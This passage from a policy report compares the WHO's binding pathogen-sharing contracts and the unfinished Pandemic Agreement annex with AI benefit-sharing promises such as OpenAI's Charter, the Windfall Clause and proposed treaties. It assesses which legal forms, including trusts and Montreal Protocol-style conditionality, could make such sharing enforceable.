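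Defenders of the exchange can reply that it is the only model under which vaccine companies have signed standing commitments to give the WHO part of their pandemic output. A levy or a rule about market approval might be better designed, but no company has signed up to either. Funding agreements are a partial exception, since AstraZeneca promised 300 million doses for COVAX in June 2020 in a $750 million deal with CEPI and Gavi. But that deal required a wealthy funder, whereas the WHO obtained its influenza commitments in return for virus samples.

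The objection about need also has less force against the PIP Framework than against a bilateral exchange, because the WHO would distribute the doses it receives by need. The objection about leverage is harder to answer. The signed contracts show that companies will make promises to get samples, but until a pandemic arrives, they don't show that companies will keep those promises.

### Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement

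The World Health Assembly agreed to extend the exchange beyond influenza when it adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Article 12, in the text reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), creates a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing System (PABS) and leaves its rules to an annex. The annex must require each participating manufacturer to sign a binding contract with the WHO and, in a pandemic emergency, to give it rapid access "targeting 20%" of its real-time production of vaccines, drugs and tests for the pathogen. The manufacturer must donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the targeted share for the WHO at affordable prices, with "flexibility" based on the manufacturer's nature and capacity.

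A company making 5 million doses of vaccine a week would have to donate at least 500,000 of them and would aim to reserve another 500,000 for sale. This 20 per cent target is twice what most influenza contracts promise. But only the donated doses are guaranteed, so the guaranteed share would stay at 10 per cent, all of it free. Third World Network (2025), which campaigns for developing countries' interests, called the 20 per cent target "weakly framed".

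The 20 per cent rule applies only in a pandemic emergency, and the WHO's director-general, not the manufacturers, determines whether there is one. However, the rule binds only "participating" manufacturers, and Article 12 does not itself force any company to take part. For a lesser international emergency, the annex must include benefit-sharing provisions but need not set a percentage. In September 2026 an Ebola outbreak was spreading with record speed in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Even with the treaty in force, such an outbreak would not trigger the 20 per cent rule unless it became a pandemic emergency.

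The provisions on technology transfer are weaker still. The annex must offer options for licensing manufacturers in developing countries, and for other transfers "as mutually agreed". Nobody could compel a company to license its know-how, whereas the 1982 seabed convention would have done so.

On export bans, Article 14 has the parties "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary. India could have argued in 2021 that its restrictions met that description. The annex must also provide for the system to facilitate vaccine exports, so negotiators could add a firmer rule there. They would be wise to do so, because a treaty between governments, unlike a contract with a company, could forbid those governments to seize the WHO's share.

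States cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement then needs sixty ratifications to take effect. Companies could still sign contracts with the WHO if their governments stayed out of the agreement. This may be important for American firms, since the United States left the WHO in January 2026.

### The dispute over the annex

Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026. On 1 May they agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026), and on 22 May the Assembly gave them another year. Third World Network (2026) mainly blames developed countries' reluctance to require users to sign a binding contract when they receive a sample or sequence. African countries had asked the Assembly for contracts between the WHO and manufacturers, and Namibia recalled that people had died of COVID-19 while vaccine "sat unused in warehouses elsewhere", according to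 Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*.

The Assembly's decision extended the negotiators' task to include developing "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO". Third World Network reports that the EU, Japan and Switzerland had tried to keep contracts out of the mandate, while developing countries wanted a standard contract attached to the annex, as SMTA2 is attached to the PIP Framework. More than 80 states had already submitted draft contracts in December 2025.

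Accounts differ on how far the EU now opposes such contracts. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, writes that the EU is against them. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, an analysis for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, finds binding contracts in the EU's own proposal. The two are probably describing different kinds of contract. The EU objects to contracts that would apply in full to every kind of user from the earliest research, but can accept binding terms that depend on what the user does. EU members and their allies would also let the annex set minimum requirements and have the WHO negotiate the rest with each manufacturer.

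The choice between a standard contract and individual negotiation affects how easily anyone could enforce the terms. Under a standard contract, every company has the same terms and an arbitrator knows what they are. Individual negotiation is more flexible but would leave the same gaps as SMTA2.

At the two-week session in July 2026, governments compared two designs. Both would have a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories, recognised sequence databases and a permanent identifier linking each sample to any sequence made from it. The designs differed mainly in how much control they gave the countries that supply the pathogens.

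| | Africa Group's federated model | EU's hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Where material and data stay | In national and regional institutions, under the supplying country's control | In existing laboratories and databases, under common rules |
| Access to sequences | After the user accepts binding terms | Several routes, including open databases |
| When benefit duties begin | At the time of access | Depending on the user and the use |

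The session ended without agreement on either model. In the African version, a vaccine company that needed data from the system would have to sign, but it might look for the same sequence elsewhere. The European version would be easier for scientists to use, but a company could download an open sequence and decide later whether to participate. The identifier would help trace data under both models, though Buder notes that it would not create a legal duty by itself.

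The parties also disagree about what companies should owe when there is no emergency. Developing countries want them to pay a subscription, transfer technology and grant non-exclusive licences for pandemic products. Cullinan (2026), in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*, reports that the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, called this "transactional approach" unsuited to getting good results and complained that the annex was holding up the whole agreement. A week later Indonesia, speaking for 33 states, answered that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to".

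Indonesia has the stronger argument on supply in a pandemic. COVAX showed that buyers who rely on goodwill after others have signed firm contracts can be left waiting for doses. The EU's concern about research is more convincing, since a university that studies a virus has no vaccine to share and a long contract might deter it. Negotiators could give researchers a short registration form and require a full contract once someone develops a product for sale, much as the PIP Framework distinguishes universities from manufacturers. It would still be difficult to catch a company that develops a product using a sequence it got from somewhere else.

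The September session made little visible progress. Governments left open whether the new system should cover influenza. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that the draft definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential carried a note saying the exclusion of influenza viruses needed further consultation. Excluding them would keep influenza under the PIP Framework, which was written for it, and avoid a difficult renegotiation of the framework's existing contracts. It would also leave influenza vaccine makers with a lower target than other companies.

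After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian co-chair reported significant progress on access and benefits, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Governments reaffirmed, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), that they would finish the annex in time for the May 2027 Assembly, and they scheduled further sessions for January, February and March.

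In December 2026 the Pandemic Agreement was therefore still not open for signature. If an influenza pandemic began before the agreement entered into force, the WHO could call on its SMTA2 contracts. It would have no comparable set of contracts for any other pathogen. The resolution that adopted the agreement (WHO, 2025) only urges states to act "on a voluntary basis" in the meantime.

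## Promises to share the benefits of AI, 2018 to 2026

Influenza vaccine makers promised doses because they wanted virus samples, but frontier AI companies needed nothing comparable from the people they promised to benefit. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, made the best-known promise in 2018, when it was still a small research charity with little to sell.

### OpenAI's Charter and the cap on profits

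OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Dennis and colleagues note that its first principle is "broadly distributed benefits". Under that heading, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all and said that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity.

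A fiduciary duty is normally one of the strictest in law, because a beneficiary can sue a trustee who neglects it. But the Charter was a statement of principles, not a contract or a trust deed. It set no amount or date, and humanity cannot sue. OpenAI was still legally bound as a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it operated, could take it to court if its directors diverted its assets from their charitable purpose.

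In March 2019 OpenAI, a charity, set up a for-profit company under its control because it needed far more capital than donors would give. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Everything above the cap would go to the charity.

This promise was much more definite than the Charter's because it identified a debtor, a recipient and a threshold, and it was part of the investors' contracts. However, the charity would receive nothing under it until the investors had made very large gains, and the parties to those contracts could agree to change them. In 2023 the press reported that OpenAI would let the cap rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, increasing it about sixfold in ten years.

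### The recapitalization of 2025

By 2024 OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was making it harder to raise money. The company planned to remove the cap and free itself from the charity's control, but in May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general, it decided to leave the charity in control. Investors had pressed OpenAI to restructure. The Japanese firm SoftBank, for example, had reserved the right to invest much less if OpenAI did not do so by the end of the year.

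OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025 and removed the caps on returns. The company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion, and a right to more if the company's value rose more than tenfold over fifteen years.

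Whether the charity gained by exchanging the old caps for a 26 per cent stake depends on how valuable the company becomes. Suppose, to simplify, that the caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total. If the company is worth $500 billion, the caps would have left the charity nothing, while the stake is worth $130 billion. If it is worth $5 trillion, the caps would have left the charity $4 trillion, while the stake is worth $1.3 trillion before any extra shares. On these invented figures, the stake is the better deal if the company is worth less than about $1.35 trillion. The charity gave up most in the case where AI becomes extraordinarily profitable, which is the case OpenAI had adopted the cap for.

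The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments from OpenAI before agreeing not to oppose its restructuring plan. Under these commitments, the OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model, and OpenAI must notify Delaware's attorney general in advance of significant changes to its governance.

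These undertakings are easier to enforce than most promises about AI because two public officials with the power to sue oversee them. But they mainly concern control and safety, and do not reserve any amount for people in other countries. The Foundation announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and to protection against AI's risks, without a binding timetable. An attorney general could act if the Foundation misused its assets, but could hardly require it to fund, for example, a clinic in Malawi.

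The company's new legal form gives outsiders little new power to enforce its public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum holding, generally 2 per cent of the shares, can sue directors for failing to balance profit against that purpose. Directors owe no duty under that law to the people the purpose is meant to help.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated about $38 million to it, sued in 2024 to enforce its original promises. He claimed that OpenAI had taken his money as a charity and then enriched its managers and investors. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to him. Even if he had won, the judgment would have rested on his donations and given the general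 public no claim.

### What other developers have promised

OpenAI's main competitors have made fewer measurable promises. Google DeepMind's mission, as Dennis and colleagues quote it, is to "ensure AI benefits everyone", which sets no amount. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and a trust with no financial stake in it can choose a majority of its board. This arrangement does not oblige the company to distribute anything. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, but that is a personal promise about their own shares. Musk's xAI started as a public benefit corporation and dropped that status in 2024.

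Before it sold shares to the public in 2004, Google told investors that it would give its foundation about 1 per cent of its equity and profits "in some form". *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google kept this promise the next year. The paper proposes that AI companies make a much larger promise of this type, and make it legally binding before they know whether they will have to pay.

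### The Windfall Clause

A company that adopts the Windfall Clause signs a contract to give away part of its profits if they ever become very large compared with the world economy. It owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output. Above that, it owes 1 per cent of the profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of any profits above 10 per cent.

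*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), the shorter version of the proposal, gives an example set in 2060 in which world output is $268 trillion and one company earns $5 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

| Part of the profit | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|
| First $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Next $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| Remaining $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
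| Total: $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away just under 10 per cent of its profit that year. An accountant could calculate the sum, which makes the clause far more precise than "broadly distributed benefits". Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, so the company would keep at least half of every extra dollar and have no reason to earn less.

O'Keefe and colleagues think companies might sign because the promise costs little in advance. They suppose that a company in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounting at 10 per cent a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year. Their formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, which reduces later payments more than the usual method of dividing by 1.1.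 The usual method gives about $1.08 billion, which is still modest for a large company, especially since it covers the whole commitment and the donor's figure was for a single year.

By O'Keefe and colleagues' method, the expected cost would be about $32 billion if the chance of the windfall were 50 per cent. A company that expects to win the AI race therefore has much less reason to sign than one that considers the prospect remote. This makes timing important, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that "the clock is ticking". No leading AI developer has announced that it has signed.

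### The case that the clause would bind

American directors must act in their company's interests, so shareholders might object to a promise to give away $488 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts give directors wide discretion over donations and judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. They compare the clause to the share options Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That sum would have been absurd pay at a company valued at $100 million earlier that year, but the options were reasonable when Facebook granted them. They argue that a clause that is cheap when the directors sign it likewise remains valid if it later becomes expensive.

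The company would sign a contract with a "distributor", an organisation that would receive the money and spend it for the common good. As a party to the contract, the distributor could sue for payment. It would play much the same role as the WHO under SMTA2.

O'Keefe and colleagues also consider how a company might escape:

- It could move profits to a subsidiary. The clause could prevent this by counting the profits of the whole corporate group.
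- It could pay out the profits as dividends first. American law already limits dividends to what is left after a company's liabilities, which would include a binding debt under the clause.
- It could sell its AI to a company that had not signed. The sale price would count as profit, so the seller would still owe a share of it.

The last answer works best for a sale at full value after the windfall has become likely. A company could sell earlier, when the technology was promising but unproven. In the 2060 example, a company that earned $250 billion from such a sale and had no other profits that year would owe nothing, because its profit would be below the first threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that other loopholes probably remain. They also write that they are "not very confident" that companies should adopt the clause at all. (OpenAI was among the funders of their work.)

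### What a court could order

If a company has earned its windfall and refuses to pay, the distributor's claim is fairly simple, because the formula sets the sum due and a court can order the company to pay it. But a company that intended to avoid paying would probably act years earlier, by repudiating the contract or selling the technology while its value was still in doubt.

In English law, the usual remedy for breach of contract is damages, which should put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had performed. When the loss depends on an uncertain event, the court estimates the chance that the event would have happened, and awards nothing if it considers that chance too speculative. A distributor claiming damages would have to persuade a judge that one company might soon earn more than 1 per cent of world output. The company would hold the technical evidence needed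 to show this, and would have every reason to withhold it.

The 2060 example shows how much the company could gain. Suppose its own engineers think the windfall has a 50 per cent chance of occurring, which makes the promise's expected cost about $32 billion. If the court accepts only a 1 per cent chance, damages come to about $650 million. In the formula C < pL + D, the cost of performing (C) is then roughly fifty times the expected damages (pL), even if the company is certain to lose in court.

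A judge can instead order the company to do what the contract requires, a remedy called specific performance. English courts won't normally order it where money is an adequate remedy, and here the contract promises money. They also refuse it when the other side gave nothing in return for the promise. If the company has already sold its technology to a buyer acting in good faith, the court will not undo the sale.

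A contract could fix the damages in advance and state that both sides regard a windfall as a realistic prospect. But English courts strike out penalties that are out of all proportion to the creditor's legitimate interest, and they could see a penalty of that kind in a clause demanding billions of dollars for breaking a promise that might never have cost anything. The parties could also let a panel of experts estimate the chance of a windfall, though the company would presumably insist on appointing sceptics. Other common-law countries have broadly similar rules, so choosing a different court may not help much.

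The objection does not defeat the clause, but it shows that the table of rates, the clause's most exact part, does not protect the distributor in the years when the company has the best opportunity to leave. A deposit or shares handed over at signing would not depend on a judge's forecast in the same way.

### Proposals between states

Governments could in principle do what a private contract cannot, because they can pass laws and control trade. Researchers have proposed several schemes, which differ in what they would share and how they would make states comply.

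*International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative in 2023, modelled on partnerships such as Gavi, to supply AI to countries that private companies serve badly. Companies may charge too much, ignore local languages and needs, or limit access to stop others from copying their models. The Collaborative would pool money from governments and development programmes to buy access from AI companies or pay them to develop suitable systems.

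The Collaborative's contracts would determine what it could demand. It could sue a company that did not provide a service it had paid for. But no rule would require companies to sell or governments to contribute, so it might have trouble raising money, as COVAX did. According to the paper, access alone would probably not help much in places that lack education, infrastructure and local businesses able to use it.

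In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose giving one international institution the exclusive right to train AI above a set amount of computing power. Member states would forbid all other such training and share the results of MAGIC's work. They would first share scientific findings such as medical breakthroughs, which cost almost nothing to pass on to one more country. Later, if MAGIC built safe general-purpose systems, they would also divide the economic gains.

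This would partly solve the problem of the unwilling holder, because the members would own the institution that owed the benefit. MAGIC resembles the Enterprise in that respect, but it would have a monopoly, which the Enterprise never had. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say how the members would divide the gains, and they leave aside whether governments would agree to the plan. MAGIC's research would also have to stay secret for security reasons, even from many of its members, so a small member might find it hard to tell whether it was receiving its share.

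Members would enforce the ban by refusing to export advanced chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would rely on the same pressure. Like the IAEA, it would promote research, access and benefit-sharing, and check that states control dangerous AI development. Only states that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. He argues that the chip trade would be easier to police than the nuclear trade because many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each type of equipment on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

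Trade in AI could provide another kind of pressure. In 2023 Robert Trager and his co-authors proposed an international organisation to certify that states enforce common safety standards. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares this with the EU's AI Act, which bars AI systems that break its rules from the European market. It also cites research that found treaties more effective when they concerned trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms. If the United States and China joined, other states would have a strong incentive to join too.

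Chip controls and trade restrictions are designed to make states obey safety rules, not to make a leading AI power that already accepts those rules share the benefits. A country that depends on American chips can hardly punish the United States by threatening not to buy them. A few countries have some leverage, such as the Netherlands, home to the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, but most developing countries do not.

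Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty under which government institutes would audit the most powerful models, and development of those models would be paused if the risks were unacceptable. They discuss benefit-sharing as a way to attract states that are not at the forefront of AI. Once a state has signed and passed the necessary laws, though, the holders have less to gain from sharing, as members of the NPT found when the nuclear suppliers exempted India.

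Dennis and colleagues describe three kinds of benefits that holders of AI could share: the resources used to make AI, such as chips, data and training; access to finished systems; and money, for example through cash transfers, shares in AI companies or a global development fund. They also distinguish between motives for sharing, because a government that wants to help poor countries grow may choose differently from one that wants to win allies or customers. They do not propose a treaty or any other way to compel governments and companies that are unwilling to share.

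### Declarations, a UN process and a White House accord

Official commitments to share the benefits of AI have remained voluntary. The Paris summit in February 2025 produced a statement in favour of inclusive AI and smaller digital divides. About sixty countries signed it, but the United States and Britain declined.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's first meeting was set for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Dennis and colleagues had suggested such a dialogue as a possible place to discuss benefit-sharing. Governments can exchange views there, but the resolution neither authorises the Dialogue to adopt binding rules nor requires anyone to share chips, systems or income.

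The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has asked for $3 billion for a Global Fund on AI, to build skills, data and computing capacity in developing countries. He said this was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. Contributions would be voluntary, like those to the IAEA's technical cooperation fund.

India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, came closer to addressing benefit-sharing. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, which refers to a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The charter aims to widen access to the basic resources for AI, but it does not specify how much any country or company should share, and the declaration describes it as voluntary and non-binding. The lack of obligations probably helps explain why the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, could accept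 the text in Delhi.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to set up internal controls, appoint an external auditor and give a board committee responsibility. The reported terms cover self-policing and include no duty to share benefits. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but it shows that the main American developers will sign a common document when the president asks them to.

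### Whether anyone should be compelled to share

The moral claim behind these efforts is broader than any of the texts. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh illustrate it with two inventions. In the seventeenth century, the Chamberlen family of barber-surgeons developed obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and babies elsewhere died for lack of them. In 1959, an engineer at Volvo invented the three-point seat belt. The company let competitors use the patent for free, and the design has since saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

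Five arguments have been made for a universal entitlement to the benefits of AI, based on human rights, beneficence, the luck of where a person is born, humanity's shared stock of knowledge, and injustice in the world economy. The first draws on the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, under which everyone has a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge three limits to the human rights argument. It may cover only technologies that people need in order to secure their basic rights, and AI seldom meets that test yet. It is unclear whether the duty falls on companies or only on states. The argument also weakens once people's basic needs are met. They rely on their other arguments to fill these gaps, but the uncertainty about who owes the duty matters most for enforcement, because a claimant has to know whom to sue. They mention open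 publication, free access, public services and coordinated international action as possible ways to deliver the benefit, and leave the choice among them to further work.

One objection to compulsory benefit-sharing is that it is unnecessary. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes between benefits that spread passively through markets and those that someone shares deliberately. By early 2025, markets had already made ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's Llama available to people in most countries, and software is easier to distribute than reactors or vaccines. The US government also has a reason to promote exports of American AI, because it wants other countries to buy from American companies instead of Chinese ones.

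The argument is convincing for ordinary use of products that companies want to sell, but less convincing for the two billion people without internet access. The market also does not help a country whose workers lose income to automation while the profits go to shareholders abroad, which is the case the Windfall Clause was written for. It also provides no access to a system that its developer or a government has decided to withhold.

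The more serious objection is that withholding the technology may be right. A model that can help design medicines may also help someone design a weapon. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing could put dangerous capabilities into more hands, or intensify competition and make developers less careful. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* raises the same problem for its Collaborative, since people could copy a widely available model or steal the files that contain it. Nuclear suppliers used this argument to withhold enrichment plants, and it was often sound, though it also suited the suppliers' interests.

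The security risk of sharing AI depends greatly on what the holder shares. Giving another country a model's files is hard to reverse, so security is a strong reason to limit it. Providing a service over the internet is safer because the provider can refuse dangerous requests and cut off users, though it can also cut off a government it dislikes. Sharing profits need not transfer any capability, so security is a poor reason to refuse it.

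## Legal forms for a binding frontier AI charter

A benefit-sharing charter is a document in which AI developers, or their host states, commit to sharing the gains of frontier AI. An enforceable charter would have to specify the benefit precisely, because no court could work out what a duty to share "AI" requires.

### What a developer could owe

The main benefits a charter could require developers to share are money, reserved computing capacity, access to models through an online interface, and the models themselves. Sharing a model means handing over its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

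| Benefit | Can an outsider measure it? | Can the provider withdraw it after misuse? | Does it spread dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes, from audited accounts | Future payments only | Not directly |
| Reserved computing capacity | Yes, in hours of use of a stated chip | Yes, if the chips stay in the provider's data centres | It can, if users train or run dangerous models |
| Access through an interface | Yes, if the contract fixes version, volume, speed and price | Yes, almost at once | Less, because the provider can screen requests |
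| Weights and know-how | Files yes, know-how poorly | No | Yes |

A share of revenue would be safer for recipients than a share of profit, because a developer that made no profit would owe them nothing under a profit share. In early 2025 Dennis and colleagues cited reports that some leading developers were operating at a loss.

Computing capacity is more flexible than money in one respect, since users can train small models with it, adapt existing ones or run applications. The charter should set a percentage rather than a number of chips, because chips improve quickly, so a fixed number would soon be worth little. The danger also depends on the type of service, since a provider that rents out raw hardware sees little of what users do with it, while one that offers a platform of ready-made tools can restrict their use. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends tiers of access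 that favour public-interest uses, with published criteria and independent review. Dennis and colleagues point out that capacity is still of limited use to a country without engineers.

A developer could comply with a loosely worded duty to give access by offering an old, slow model or by setting a price that few people can pay. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. That is $240 a year, about a fifth of average income in a country at the top of the World Bank's low-income group.

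Model weights are the only one of these benefits that a recipient could keep using after the developer broke its promise, but the security risk probably limits sharing to older models or narrow ones built for tasks such as medical diagnosis. For the other benefits, someone other than the developer should make the final decision to cut off a user, because the developer could otherwise default on its obligations by cutting users off.

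### Six forms compared

The same six questions that applied to reactors, nodules and vaccines also separate the possible legal forms for AI.

| Form | Who owes | Amount | What makes it due | Who could sue | Cost of default | Can a government stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General treaty clause | Host states | Usually vague | Usually no definite event | Other parties, if the host accepts a court | Mostly reputation | Yes, since the government is the debtor |
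| International operator | The operator | Limited by what it owns | A recipient's application | Recipients, in arbitration | Damages from the operator's assets | Yes, where the assets are or by cutting off supplies |
| Licence condition | Each licensed developer | Set by law | The grant of the licence | The national regulator | Fines or loss of the licence | Yes, by waiving the condition |
| Standard contract | Each developer that signs | A fixed share | A date in the contract | The international body, in arbitration | Damages | Yes, and the ban may excuse the developer |
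| Assets in trust | The trustee | The assets | A date or a certified event | Beneficiaries or a named enforcer | The developer has already paid | Yes, where the trustee holds the assets |
| Reciprocal conditionality | Host states | Negotiated at intervals | Each funding period | Nobody has to | Recipients stop complying | Yes, at the price of their compliance |

A general treaty clause is the easiest form to negotiate but the hardest to enforce, as Article IV of the NPT showed. It binds only governments, so a developer would owe nothing until its own legislature acted. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for an international consensus on coordinated management of computing power, data, algorithms and chips. Such a consensus could make a treaty easier to reach, but it would not specify how many chips a claimant was owed. Negotiators could add quantities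 and a court with compulsory jurisdiction, as they did for the seabed in 1982. The states with mining technology stayed out of that treaty until they got better terms.

An international operator would own what it shares, so it would not have to collect from an unwilling debtor. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites two nuclear precedents: the IAEA's fuel bank and the Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed after the Second World War but which never came into being. Uranium keeps for decades, but an AI chip loses much of its value within a few years. An operator would therefore need new money and chips continually, and governments never gave the Enterprise even its first mine. It would also struggle to train its own frontier models. Dennis and colleagues estimate that the computing used for training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's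 Gemini Ultra, and Belfield expects such costs to reach tens of billions if trends continue. The operator could run other companies' models, but it would then depend on those companies.

A government could instead attach the duty to a licence. Belfield suggests that only developers who follow safety rules should be able to accumulate large stocks of advanced chips, and that regulators might in time approve the largest training runs in advance. A legislature could make benefit-sharing another condition of that approval. Telecoms regulators similarly require mobile operators to cover unprofitable rural areas in return for radio spectrum. But unlike rural customers, foreign beneficiaries of an AI licence cannot vote in the country that issues it. Unless the law let them sue, they would depend on a regulator being willing to close one of its country's leading companies for their sake.

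A standard contract between each developer and an international body would follow the model of SMTA2, the WHO's agreement with influenza vaccine makers. The body could take a developer to arbitration, and the award would be enforceable in most countries. The contract's weakness is that no international body controls anything AI developers need as much as vaccine makers need viruses. Separate deals could weaken it further. Hampton and colleagues warn that bilateral deals can undermine shared systems for viruses, and a country with cheap electricity might likewise prefer its own deal with a developer to a common contract.

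Assets in trust work differently because the developer hands over the assets before it knows whether it will want to default. The OpenAI Foundation's shares are the nearest precedent, although they serve the Foundation's mission and no foreign state has a claim on them. If a company worth $500 billion put 2 per cent of its shares in trust for developing countries, the trust would start with $10 billion, more than three times what the UN Secretary-General has requested for his Global Fund on AI. The beneficiaries could sue a trustee who misused the shares, but the trust deed would also have to prohibit the company from issuing new shares that diluted the trust's holding and from moving its best technology into another company.

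Cash funds are simpler but usually depend on donors. *Advancing a Global Framework* suggests running AI development funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, and mentions the Global Environment Facility as a model. Donors pledge money to that facility every four years, so its funding is prepaid only to the extent that they have honoured their pledges.

### The Montreal Protocol's fund

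The sixth form, reciprocal conditionality, makes recipients' duties depend on the benefits they receive. Its precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

The Protocol originally gave developing countries a grace period in which they could increase their use of these chemicals (IISD, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026). China and India stayed out anyway, and their growing demand for refrigerators could have cancelled other countries' cuts. In London in 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

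The London meeting also made the exchange part of the treaty. Under Article 5, developing countries' performance of their duties "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" and of technology transfer. A developing country that has taken all practicable steps but cannot comply because it received too little help may notify the Protocol's secretariat. The other parties must then consider the matter at their next meeting and cannot start non-compliance proceedings against that country in the meantime. Its duties do not lapse automatically. No country appears to have used the procedure, but because of it donors cannot cut funding and still count on full compliance.

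Developed countries contribute to the Multilateral Fund according to the UN scale of assessments, which is based mainly on national income. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. Some contributors, including Russia, left their shares unpaid for years, and the Protocol sets no specific penalty for this. Even so, the fund has received more than $4 billion since 1991. At one meeting in July 2026, its committee approved $111.3 million for work in 93 countries (Multilateral Fund, *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee*, 2026).

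The treaty fixes how contributors divide the funding but not the total, which the parties negotiate every three years after an expert panel estimates the need. For 2027 to 2029 the panel's latest estimate was $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat announced that the parties agreed in November 2026 on $695 million, of which $360 million was new money and the rest was unspent funds from earlier years. That is 57 per cent of the panel's lower figure and 28 per cent below the record $965 million for the previous three years, reported in KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

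This does not necessarily break a promise. According to IISD, Australia and the United States argued in July that the previous package had far exceeded developing countries' needs, and the $335 million left over gives that argument some support. But the treaty sets no figure that a country could cite if it disagreed.

The Protocol can also penalise recipients, so both sides have something to lose. In 2025 the parties suspended a member's trading rights for the first time, barring North Korea from trade in one group of refrigerants. The developing countries' threat is credible mainly because ozone damage also harms the donors. A similar clause for AI would need a duty whose suspension would harm the holders.

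### What excluded states could withhold

No excluded state has the equivalent of a virus sample, but several have something that at least one holder needs.

| What a state could withhold | States that have it | Holders that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | EU members, India, Brazil | American developers more than Chinese ones |
| Data-centre sites and energy | Gulf states, Norway | American developers short of power at home |
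| Minerals | Democratic Republic of Congo, Rwanda, Chile | Equipment makers in both the United States and China |
| Chip-making inputs | Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea | The United States heavily; China for what it can still buy |
| Help in policing chip exports | Malaysia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | The US government |
| Adherence to limits on AI | States with chips and engineers | Any holder that fears a new rival or an accident |

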